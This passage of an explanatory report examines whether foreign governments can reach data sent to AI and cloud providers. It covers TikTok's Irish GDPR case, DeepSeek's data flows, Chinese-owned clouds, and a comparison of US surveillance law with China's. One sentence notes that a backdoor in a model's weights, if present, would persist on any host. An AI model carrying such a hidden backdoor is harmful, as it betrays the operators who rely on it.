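On that point TikTok relied on what it called the territoriality principle, arguing that the Chinese authorities have no lawful power to make people or organisations in China provide data stored elsewhere. Since the servers were in Singapore and the United States, TikTok argued, the Chinese laws at issue would not apply to them. Huawei's lawyers had also made a territorial argument in 2018, but they were defending subsidiaries and employees outside China. TikTok needed the principle to protect data being viewed on screens in China, which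 is much harder to defend.

The DPC rejected the argument because TikTok had not dealt with the copies of data processed temporarily in China. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* explains that TikTok's assessments did not establish that the principle would stop the authorities from obtaining data during that processing. The DPC therefore did not have to decide how far Chinese law reaches a server in Singapore.

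### Why the clauses and technical measures fell short

TikTok encrypted the data, controlled which employees could open it, and protected the network they used. Agreements made within the group in 2020 and 2022 set out each company's duties, and TikTok had procedures for requests from law enforcement. It argued that these safeguards kept access secure and authorised, and that this made up for the weaknesses in Chinese law.

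Bateman notes that the encryption covered data while it crossed the network and while it was stored on disk. This helps against a thief who taps a cable or steals a disk, but much less against a state that can pressure an authorised employee, who sees the data in readable form. The contracts had a similar weakness, since an agreement between two ByteDance companies does not bind a Chinese intelligence agency.

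The DPC formally found only that TikTok had failed to show that the clauses and measures worked, not that every possible set of measures would fail. TikTok had assumed that the territoriality principle kept the Chinese laws from applying to the data, so it had not properly assessed the danger and could not choose measures to meet it.

Bateman asks whether this reasoning makes most international data transfers unlawful in practice. It makes compliance difficult for a company whose staff need readable data in a country where the authorities can override a contract. Many companies have support teams in such countries, and few have the resources to produce a convincing study of each country's security laws. But the rule still allows them to send less data, or data that the recipient cannot link to a person.

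### The fine and the orders

Of the €530 million fine, the DPC imposed €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not name China as a destination or explain that staff there could read data stored in Singapore and the United States. A new policy in December 2022 did both, and the DPC accepted it.

The DPC's orders mattered more than the fine for concerns about access from China. The DPC told TikTok to suspend the transfers and bring its processing into line with the GDPR within six months of the end of the appeal period. Any European data that was in China through remote access when the order took effect had to "cease being processed in China immediately".

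To meet the deadline, TikTok would have had to cut off remote access for thousands of employees in China by late March 2026, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. That number gives some idea of how widely remote access can spread within a company even when all its servers are outside China.

### The data that was in China after all

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had told the DPC that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, weeks before the final decision, it corrected this. It had discovered in February that "limited" European data had been stored on Chinese servers, and said it had since deleted the data. The DPC expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate evidence but confined its decision to remote access. On 4 July 2025, it opened a separate inquiry into the storage.

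The disclosure weakens TikTok's defence, because the territoriality principle, as TikTok described it, protects only data stored outside China. TikTok deserves some credit for reporting the problem, but for more than three years it had given a regulator the wrong answer about where its data was, apparently without knowing it. An operator that asks an AI supplier the same question has far less power than a regulator to check the answer.

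### TikTok's defence and the appeal

TikTok says it has never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data and has never given them any (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). The DPC's decision does not contradict this. The DPC found that TikTok had not shown adequate protection, but it made no finding that China had taken the data, so the decision is not proof of Chinese spying.

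The statement does not rebut the legal charge, because the GDPR test is how well data is protected, whether or not anyone has abused it. The statement is also limited as evidence, because an agency could approach ByteDance, or a single engineer, without sending TikTok a request, and China's secrecy rules might stop that engineer from reporting the approach.

The day after the fine, China's foreign ministry said the country "has never and will never require" companies or individuals to collect or store data "by illegal means", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That last qualification removes much of the reassurance, because a demand under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China, and the DPC's concern was about what Chinese law permits.

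TikTok also pointed to Project Clover, its programme for protecting European data. Freshfields, another law firm, says the project includes storage in Europe, strict access controls, privacy-enhancing technology and outside reviews. The DPC considered these changes but still ordered the suspension.

TikTok appealed to the Irish High Court on eleven grounds. The appeal automatically put the fines on hold but not the orders, so TikTok asked for a stay on those too. It claimed that suspension could cost it more than €1 billion that it would never recover, and would force it to relocate thousands of employees, according to Matheson's *Raising the bar*. Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* reports that Justice Rory Mulcahy granted the stay in November 2025, on condition that TikTok tell its users about the DPC's decision in plain language and do what it could to have the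 appeal heard by March 2026. The DPC challenged the stay in the Supreme Court and lost on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*.

Mulcahy ruled on the main appeal on 3 June 2026 and upheld both findings that TikTok had broken the GDPR. TikTok had argued that it was enough for a company to satisfy itself that the data was safe. The judge thought this unworkable, because a company that must make an assessment must make an adequate one. He also held that the DPC did not need to study Chinese law independently, since it was enough to find a gap in TikTok's assessment.

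That last point limits the case's relevance to the argument over the National Intelligence Law. Neither the regulator nor the court produced an authoritative reading of the law. They worked from TikTok's account of it and found that account incomplete, so another company with a better assessment might, in principle, win.

The judge found two mistakes by the DPC, as Arthur Cox explains. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted. It had also concluded, without giving reasons, that Project Clover did not justify a different remedy. The project includes pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. Neither mistake affected the findings against TikTok, but both might have affected the orders. The judge therefore set aside the suspension and compliance orders and sent the question of remedies back to the DPC.

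TikTok can therefore keep making the transfers while the DPC reconsiders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). DPC chair Des Hogan told Halpin on 30 June that the regulator would decide whether to impose new sanctions. If it did, the process would start again and TikTok could appeal again. The DPC appears not to have issued a new order by early December 2026.

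The June ruling upheld the DPC's right to impose fines but left the amount for a further judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, although some reports wrongly said that it had also upheld the €530 million. Mulcahy delivered the further judgment on 30 June. A court must confirm Irish data protection fines before they fall due. By September 2026, the DPC had received barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion it had imposed on all companies, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). TikTok can therefore have paid very little of its share, if anything.

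### An AI provider with servers in Frankfurt

Suppose a Hangzhou company runs its AI model on servers in Frankfurt for a German water company. The prompts, uploaded documents and answers are all stored in Germany, but when the model gives a bad answer, an engineer in Hangzhou opens the conversation to find out why.

On the DPC's reasoning, the engineer's access is a transfer to China if the conversation contains personal data. Maintenance logs often contain personal data because they name staff and contractors. The provider would need standard contractual clauses or another safeguard, and an assessment of Chinese law that covers the copy on the engineer's computer. Promising "data stored in Germany" in a sales brochure would not meet these requirements, and neither would encrypting a file that is decrypted when the engineer opens it.

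The location of the copy also matters under the Chinese statutes. The Cybersecurity Law's duty to assist the authorities covers only networks in China, but those could well include the office network in Hangzhou on which the engineer reads the prompt. The water company would be exposed whether or not the National Intelligence Law applies abroad, a question on which lawyers disagree.

Pseudonymisation would probably help this provider less than it helps TikTok. A video app keeps much of its data in tables, where software can replace a user's name with a code. A prompt is free text, and a phrase such as "the night supervisor at the north pumping station" identifies someone without naming them. Removing every such phrase would still leave operational details, such as the description of a faulty pump.

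That description shows a limit of the GDPR, which covers only personal data. Pressure readings, valve settings and network diagrams are usually not personal data, so a provider could comply fully with the regulation and still let engineers in China read the information most useful to a saboteur. A utility can apply the DPC's reasoning about access, but it needs its own rules for technical secrets.

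The obvious remedy is to give nobody in China access to customers' data. Staff in Europe could investigate faults and send Hangzhou invented examples that reproduce them. The DPC's decision would then be much less relevant to the provider, because it concerned access that employees actually had and did not treat Chinese ownership itself as a breach. The decision does not settle the case of a parent company that has no access today but could order its subsidiary to restore it, or could add it through a software update. The water company would have to ask who controls the permissions and whether anyone in Frankfurt could see and block a change.

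The GDPR test would be the same for an American AI company whose engineers in Shanghai can read European prompts.

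## DeepSeek's app and the cloud companies that handle its data

In its current privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data in China. The data goes straight from the user to a company in Hangzhou and, as IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* points out, no European company handles it first. DeepSeek therefore cannot make the argument for its chatbot that TikTok made to regulators, which was that it kept European users' data outside China and that Chinese law could not reach it there.

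When DeepSeek's app arrived in Europe, its privacy policy did not mention where it stored data. DeepSeek added the location for European users only on 14 February 2025. Italy's data protection authority had already banned the service on 30 January, after DeepSeek answered its questions inadequately and claimed that EU law did not apply, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it unlawfully transferred users' data to China.

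Under the current policy, DeepSeek may keep prompts for as long as the user has an account and use them to train its models. It may share prompts with service providers, other companies in its group, and with public authorities if it believes in good faith that it needs to. Western AI companies reserve similar rights, but the authorities most able to make demands of DeepSeek are Chinese.

The policy does not cover products that other developers build on DeepSeek's platform. DeepSeek leaves it to those developers to tell their users what happens to the data, so the buyer of such a product has to check the developer's policy.

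### From the phone to the server

NowSecure (2025), an American company that sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's app on real iPhones in early 2025 and examined what it sent. If an engineer at a water company had installed that version to ask why a pump kept tripping, the app would have registered the phone before the engineer typed anything, sending details such as its language and operating system. The app sent some of this data unencrypted, so anyone with access to the network could have read or changed it. Apple's software normally blocks unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek had switched off that protection for the whole app.

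NowSecure also found that the app encrypted the user's ID with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app's own code. Anyone can extract such a key and decipher the data (Krebs on Security, 2025). NowSecure found that the app also left a username, a password and encryption keys in a database on the phone, where someone holding the unlocked phone could sometimes recover them.

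These mistakes are careless, but they do not show that prompts travelled unencrypted. NowSecure warned businesses that they risked exposing "prompt data", but its list of 28 network addresses shows that chats used an encrypted connection. Only two of the 28 lacked encryption, and the app used those to set itself up and profile the device. An eavesdropper would have been unable to read the engineer's question on its way to DeepSeek, which would have decrypted it to answer it.

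A spy can still use details about the device to decide whose prompts are worth reading. NowSecure gives the admittedly contrived example of two people who ask which elements are common in nanoparticles. One appears to be a student working on a paper. The other has the latest iPad and connects through FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, which would make that person a much more interesting target.

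Several of the 28 addresses belonged to ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine (also called Volcengine), and NowSecure saw the app send device data to it. One of these addresses led to a server in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. NowSecure noted that companies use local servers for speed or to satisfy regulators, but might also use them to hide where data ends up. It had no evidence of which reason applied here. A test on a phone can show which server first receives the data, but not what the server's owner then does with it.

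### What South Korea found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission could question DeepSeek directly. The app launched there in January 2025 and gained about 1.5 million users. In February the commission suspended new downloads after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken some Korean privacy rules into account.

The commission published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that four companies received the information.

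One of them was Volcano Engine, which received data that included the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps. The engineer's question about the pump could therefore have reached two Chinese companies. NowSecure had seen only device data go from the phone to Volcano Engine, so DeepSeek may have forwarded the prompts from its own servers.

DeepSeek told the commission that it had used Volcano Engine to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April. Most online companies rent services from an outside cloud, but people who already had the app could keep using it after the transfers stopped, so DeepSeek evidently did not need to send their prompts to Volcano Engine.

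The commission recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had transferred, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. DeepSeek had ten days to accept. If it did, the recommendation would have the force of an official correction order, and DeepSeek would have to report on what it had done, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

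During the inspection, DeepSeek had already introduced age checks and, on 17 March, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. On 28 April it published a privacy policy in Korean and downloads resumed, but it accepted only part of the commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission later presented the case in the final round of a competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

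The Korean case is the best public evidence of where users' DeepSeek prompts have gone, because a regulator reported the transfer and DeepSeek did not dispute it. The commission did not report that either company had given prompts to the Chinese state, so the case is not evidence of espionage. The remedy was narrow because, even if Volcano Engine deleted its copies, DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, still had the prompts. DeepSeek's current privacy policy would allow a similar arrangement for users in other countries, because it lets the company share what they type with service providers "as necessary".

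### The China Mobile code

The evidence that DeepSeek sends data through China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is much weaker. In 2019 the United States refused China Mobile permission to operate there, and it has since linked the company to the Chinese military. In February 2025 Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found links to China Mobile's identity-checking systems in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The code was heavily obfuscated, which made it very hard for a person to read.

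Tau (2025) reports in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* that two academic security experts, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, confirmed the links to China Mobile. Nobody saw data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America, but the researchers could not rule out that some users' data was sent there. They did not examine the phone app.

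Everything beyond this is inference. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods. An ordinary explanation could be that DeepSeek lets China Mobile's customers in China log in through their phone company. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it hard to believe that the code was accidental, but a login feature would also be deliberate.

In April 2025, the US House of Representatives' select committee on China went much further, presenting as a finding that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. It also claimed that DeepSeek's reliance on this infrastructure ensures that the data passes through networks the Chinese government controls. Yet the committee conceded that the extent of any transmission was unconfirmed, and it relied on press reports of Feroot's discovery for the link to China Mobile.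 DeepSeek's own privacy policy shows that Americans' data goes to China, but the committee did not establish that the data goes through China Mobile.

### Chinese-owned clouds outside China

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all sell cloud services outside China, ByteDance under the name BytePlus. A German water company that hires one of them will usually sign a contract with a subsidiary in Singapore or Europe whose parent company has its headquarters in China. The customer can't tell from that ownership whether anyone in China can open its files.

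That depends more on who administers the servers. The company that owns the building in Frankfurt may only supply power and physical security. The cloud company's administrators install updates, investigate faults and sometimes need emergency access to a customer's machine, all of which they can do from another continent. Large cloud companies tend to run much the same software everywhere, and many of the engineers who know these four companies' software best are likely to be in China. If engineers there can read a European customer's personal data, their access would count as a transfer under the Irish regulator's reasoning about TikTok. A customer should ask where the administrators work, who approves emergency access, and whether the customer can see a record of each use.

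The third question is who controls the encryption keys. In the simplest arrangement, the cloud company creates and holds them, so it can decrypt whatever it stores. Many cloud companies let customers control a key inside the company's key-management system. The customer can then cut off access later, but still has to trust that system. In the strictest arrangement, the customer keeps the key on its own equipment, and the cloud company has to request it whenever it needs to open a file.

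Encryption does not normally hide a prompt from the computer running the model. The model must have the prompt unencrypted because it breaks the text into tokens and calculates the answer from them. Encryption can protect a maintenance log, for example, on its way to the server and while it is stored on a disk, but the readable text is in the server's memory for the seconds or minutes in which the model is working.

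There are partial ways round this. Cryptographers have methods for calculating with encrypted data, but these are still far too slow for everyday use with large models. Some newer chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. The customer can also check which software is running there before sending anything. This could make it much harder for a dishonest administrator to read the data, although the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software that handles the prompt.

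### The White House memorandum on Alibaba

On 15 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), the memo claimed that Alibaba gave customer data to the Chinese authorities and military, including IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records. The memo also mentioned "different AI-related services", according to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025).

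If this is true, it would be much stronger evidence than anything known about DeepSeek, because it would show a Chinese cloud company actually handing over customers' data. But the public has not seen the evidence for the accusation, and the Financial Times could not independently verify the claims. The memo also gave no details of what the military was supposedly targeting in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

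Even if true, the accusation is hard to apply to a water company's AI model. Alibaba runs online shops as well as a cloud, and the IP addresses and payment records could come from either. The reported list of customer data does not mention prompts or stored files. "AI-related services" could mean that Alibaba supplied the military with AI, rather than that it let the military read what other customers type.

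Alibaba told AFP that the claims were "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" that wanted to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing would never require companies to provide data located abroad "in violation of local laws". This promise is more useful than the foreign ministry's statement after the TikTok fine, which ruled out only "illegal means" without specifying whose law would apply. But it covers only data located abroad, so it doesn't protect the user data that DeepSeek's app stores in China.

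John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, took the report as confirmation of what he already believed. In the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025), he argues that Chinese companies are subject to Chinese law anywhere in the world, so Alibaba "has no choice" but to give up sensitive data. Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches, and even if he is right, a power to demand data does not prove that anyone handed it over.

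On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, but the listing does not confirm the memo either. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said Alibaba had ties to the commission that oversees state-owned assets and contributed to China's defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba sued, denying any relationship with the commission. It argued that the ministry is a regulator, not an affiliate, since every company in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules.

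That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Alibaba is a military company, but it is less reassuring to cloud customers, who are concerned that Alibaba has to do what the Chinese authorities require.

The case is still open. In October 2026 a federal judge barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to firms for doing business with Alibaba's lobbyists. The ruling left Alibaba on the blacklist (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

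### One maintenance log, four routes

Suppose the German water company's maintenance log records that pump 3 at the north station keeps overheating, that a spare part will take six weeks to arrive, and that a named contractor has the key to the gate. An engineer gives the log to a DeepSeek model and asks which repair to do first. The weights and the question are the same each time, and only the place where the model runs changes.

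If the engineer uses DeepSeek's own service, the log goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, and DeepSeek may share it with service providers. China could compel DeepSeek and any provider based in China to hand over the log under statutes that plainly apply there, without relying on a broad reading of the National Intelligence Law. An encrypted connection would stop others from reading the log on its way, but DeepSeek has to decrypt it on arrival. If the water company kept the keys to itself, the model could not process the log. The engineer could replace the names of the station and the contractor with codes before sending the log, but it would still describe the equipment.

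When a DeepSeek model runs on a Chinese-owned cloud in Frankfurt, the cloud company's subsidiary holds the log in Germany, and DeepSeek may never receive it. The Chinese government could compel the parent company to get the log, either by instructing the subsidiary or, if the parent's staff in China have remote access, by reading it themselves. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could also compel the subsidiary directly.

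Customer-held keys make the most difference on this route. If the water company keeps its old logs on the same cloud but holds the keys itself, an order to the parent would produce only encrypted files. The log that the model is reading at that moment is still exposed, as is anything the cloud later saves in readable form, such as a record of the conversation. Withdrawing the key later prevents further decryption but cannot recall copies already made. Confidential computing or a real bar on access from China would protect the live prompt better than the keys would.

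NowSecure suggested a third route to businesses: using DeepSeek's model through a company such as Microsoft. The American or European cloud company would then hold the log, so DeepSeek would have nothing to hand over if China ordered it to. China could still pressure any of the cloud company's staff in China who can read customers' data. If customers held the encryption keys, stored logs would be protected from the cloud company and from any government that can compel it, including the American one. The prompt would again be readable while the model works on it.

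The last option is for the water company to run the model on its own disconnected servers. Only the company would then hold the log, so China would have no supplier it could compel to hand it over. China could still try to recruit or pressure an employee or a maintenance contractor, as it could to get any of the company's other files. Encrypting the disks with keys the company holds protects the log if someone steals a server. The servers must stay disconnected, because a backup to an outside cloud or a support contractor with remote access would give someone else a way to reach the log.

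None of these moves changes the model's weights. NowSecure warned that the model's built-in censorship would remain on any host unless someone modified the model. A backdoor, if there is one, would also remain.

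## How US law reaches data held abroad, and how China's differs

If a water company moves its maintenance log from a Chinese-owned cloud in Frankfurt to an American-owned one, it becomes much harder for the Chinese government to demand the log and easier for the US government. Critics of the restrictions on Chinese AI object that every major state can do what Western governments accuse China of doing. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, lists American, Chinese and Indian laws together as threats to French data. India's 2023 data protection act can require companies to give the state personal data even when they process it outside India.

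The objection is right about how far American law reaches. It is much weaker on who can stop a demand.

### From a Dublin data centre to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft refused to retrieve them, arguing that an American warrant could not authorise a search in Ireland. The government replied that no search would take place in Ireland, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States. TikTok later made a similar argument to Microsoft's when it told the Irish regulator that Chinese law does not apply to servers outside China.

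The trial court sided with the government, but in July 2016 an appeals court ruled for Microsoft, holding that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not reach data abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but before it ruled, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which took effect on 23 March 2018. The government obtained a new warrant under that act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

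Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must disclose communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. "Control" matters most, because a company can control a file stored on someone else's server. Richard points out that the act covers data held by American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and can also cover foreign companies with American customers. Lawyers disagree about whether Beijing can use a Chinese parent company to obtain a Singapore subsidiary's data, but the CLOUD Act leaves little doubt that the US government can obtain a foreign subsidiary's data through its American parent.

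But the act extended the reach of existing criminal procedure rather than creating a new power to spy. To get the content of a customer's files, investigators must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, though they can get basic account details with less. A company that hosts an AI model for the public probably falls under the act, because the law covers computer processing as well as storage. Even so, a German water company's list of failing pumps would very rarely be evidence of a US crime.

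### Section 702 and its lapse

An American intelligence agency that wanted the list would be more likely to use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. The section lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States, without a separate court order for each person.

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves, by phone number or email address, and direct companies to help. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the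 official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

The government can issue directives to "electronic communication service providers", which Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes as mainly the big American technology and telecoms companies. In 2024 Congress widened the term to include most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Because the purpose is foreign intelligence, a target need not be suspected of a crime, so an engineer at a foreign utility could in principle be targeted. Apple's transparency report lists emails, photos and device backups among the material that a FISA order can require, and an order could probably require saved conversations with an AI model too.

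Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives failed to extend it, but collection under it continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders and directives remain in force until they run out, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

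Supporters want to renew the power before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 offers a third model. A minister signs the most intrusive warrants, and a senior judge must approve them. The minister can also serve a company, including one outside the United Kingdom, with a "technical capability notice". This secret order requires the company to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants, including the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers, reportedly after receiving such a notice. This power is at least as close to a legal order for a backdoor as anything in the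 Chinese statutes.

### Microsoft's answer under oath

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit consent, he said he could not, PPC Land reports. According to ActuIA, the senators were told, "If we are compelled, we provide the data," although Carniaux said no European company or public body had been affected so far.

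This answer accurately described the law and was not an admission that data had leaked. Any American cloud company would have to give the same answer, and a lawyer for Alibaba could not honestly promise more. The inquiry still took it seriously. Its summary, the French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, calls the decision to host France's national health data platform with Microsoft a clear error, "if not a political fault".

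Another French inquiry, in the National Assembly, returned to the question on 13 May 2026. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, whether the company would have to hand over French data once a judge had approved the demand and every appeal had failed. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), records no yes-or-no answer, which Chatelain took as a yes. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never given foreign authorities data from a French public-sector customer, and that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. The private-company case is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's assurance, unless it came after his testimony or the company was not European.

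De Bilbao argued that legal challenges and encryption together reduce the chance of disclosure to practically nothing. The encryption argument is more convincing for stored files than for AI, because a model needs the prompt unencrypted. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, doubts this argument even for stored files, because customers usually keep their encryption keys in the cloud too.

*Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (Chatelain, 2026) concluded that the legal and technical guarantees do not remove the risk.

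### The safeguards compared

In a criminal investigation, an American judge has to approve each demand for the content of someone's files. Under Section 702, a court approves the rules once a year, and officials choose which foreigners to target. The Chinese laws give judges no role. In this respect, Section 702 is closer to the Chinese laws than American criminal procedure is.

Providers can contest a US demand for data in court. Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for more than four years, agreeing to a formal finding of contempt so that it could appeal, and kept selling software to the government throughout. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask a court to cancel a demand for a foreigner's data if complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with Washington, such as the United Kingdom. For other countries, the provider has to rely on comity, a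 looser doctrine under which judges weigh the interests of the two states.

Providers can also challenge Section 702 directives, but only before the secret court. De Bilbao told the deputies that Microsoft had won a case in federal court over a FISA order. In 2008, Yahoo resisted directives under a forerunner of Section 702. It lost, lost again on appeal, and complied. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company in the case until 2013. No company is publicly known to have taken such a demand to court in China.

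The American government publishes the number of Section 702 targets every year and often releases the court's opinions with parts blacked out. By early December it had not released the March 2026 order, although the two senior members of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for it in April. Companies publish counts of the demands they receive, but the law allows Google to report FISA demands only as a range, such as 0 to 500. Amazon's cloud company told the deputies that it had given the American government no data from companies or governments outside the United States, and that this count included secret demands. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, did not see how a company could publish an exact figure for demands it must keep secret. US disclosure has these gaps, but China publishes no comparable figures.

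The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can order an American provider to comply with a demand for data and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Yahoo faced a threatened fine of $250,000 a day. An American company can therefore roughly predict the penalty for refusing. In China, the intelligence law's penalties fall on individuals, and a company must also consider the state's informal power over it, which makes the consequences of refusing harder to predict.

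The American system is weakest in its protection of foreigners. Congress has argued for years about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data, but the proposed rule covers only searches for information about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers, surely correctly, that the agencies could still search foreigners' data without a warrant. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it found American surveillance disproportionate and the remedies inadequate.

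President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that lets people in approved countries complain to a special review court. That court sits inside the executive branch, and a later president could abolish it. Latombe challenged the EU's decision to accept this arrangement and lost in September 2025. China's intelligence law offers foreigners no comparable procedure.

### A difference of degree or of kind

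The US and Chinese systems can look much alike to a foreign customer. Each state can order a company to hand over a foreigner's data and keep quiet about it, and the company's nationality matters more than the server's location. US law is more explicit about data held abroad. US collection is also documented, with hundreds of thousands of foreign targets a year, whereas nobody has published a case of China using its intelligence law to take a foreign customer's data. Secrecy may explain the lack of published cases, but a French utility that considers only documented collection has more reason to worry about the US than about China.

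The American safeguards also depend partly on politics. Six days before Section 702 expired, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Executive Order 12333 already allows American agencies to collect data abroad by their own technical means, including in bulk, without asking a company for it.

One argument that the two systems differ in kind is that American courts and legislators sometimes block their own government. An appeals court stopped it from getting the Dublin emails, and it needed a public act of Congress to win. In June 2026 Congress let a surveillance power lapse that, according to the government, contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). It is hard to imagine China's legislature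 letting its security ministry lose a comparable power.

A company that knows it can challenge the government in court, and might win, also has less reason to do officials informal favours. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple publicly refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. This is the more important precedent for AI because it concerned changing a product rather than handing over data. The US government did try to compel the change, which supports the critics, but Apple's customers knew about it within a day and Apple was not punished for refusing.

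Because of the courts, US law differs in kind from China's when the state wants evidence of a crime or a change to a product. For intelligence collection on foreigners, the difference looks more like one of degree. An American court supervises the collection programme, but no judge reviews the choice of individual targets, such as an engineer in Lyon or Hamburg.

For critical infrastructure, the supplier country's relationship with the customer's country probably matters more than its courts. Germany and the United States are treaty allies, so an American agency would have little use for knowing which German pump was about to fail. A government preparing for a possible conflict with Germany or its allies would have a use for that information. This argument would hold even if China had independent judges, and it is the best reason for an American ally to treat American and Chinese suppliers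 differently.

It also has a weakness, because relations can change faster than laws. Washington has imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou. According to Chatelain, American digital services cut him off automatically and he lost means of payment. In this case one person lost access to services, and the issue was not seizure of data. But a utility that runs on American software could reasonably ask what would happen to it in a serious quarrel between its government and Washington.

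### A country allied with neither

A water company in Indonesia, which has no alliance with either power, benefits much less from these distinctions. Its government has no CLOUD Act agreement with Washington, and the special review court mainly serves Europeans. American criminal procedure would still protect the company, since a judge has to approve a demand for its files, but it has almost no protection against Section 702. The argument from alliance doesn't help it either, so it has to judge which government is more likely to want its data and which might want to stop its pumps. A company in Vietnam, which has a territorial dispute with China, could reach a different answer.

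Such a country could write one rule for all foreign suppliers, as France has begun to do. French law already requires central government bodies to put especially sensitive data with hosts that are immune to non-European laws, whether American or Chinese. A bill would extend this to larger local authorities from 2030. Certified services cost 25% to 40% more than a provider's ordinary ones, according to Richard. The Senate's law committee therefore restricted the bill to sensitive data and exempted towns of fewer than 30,000 people.

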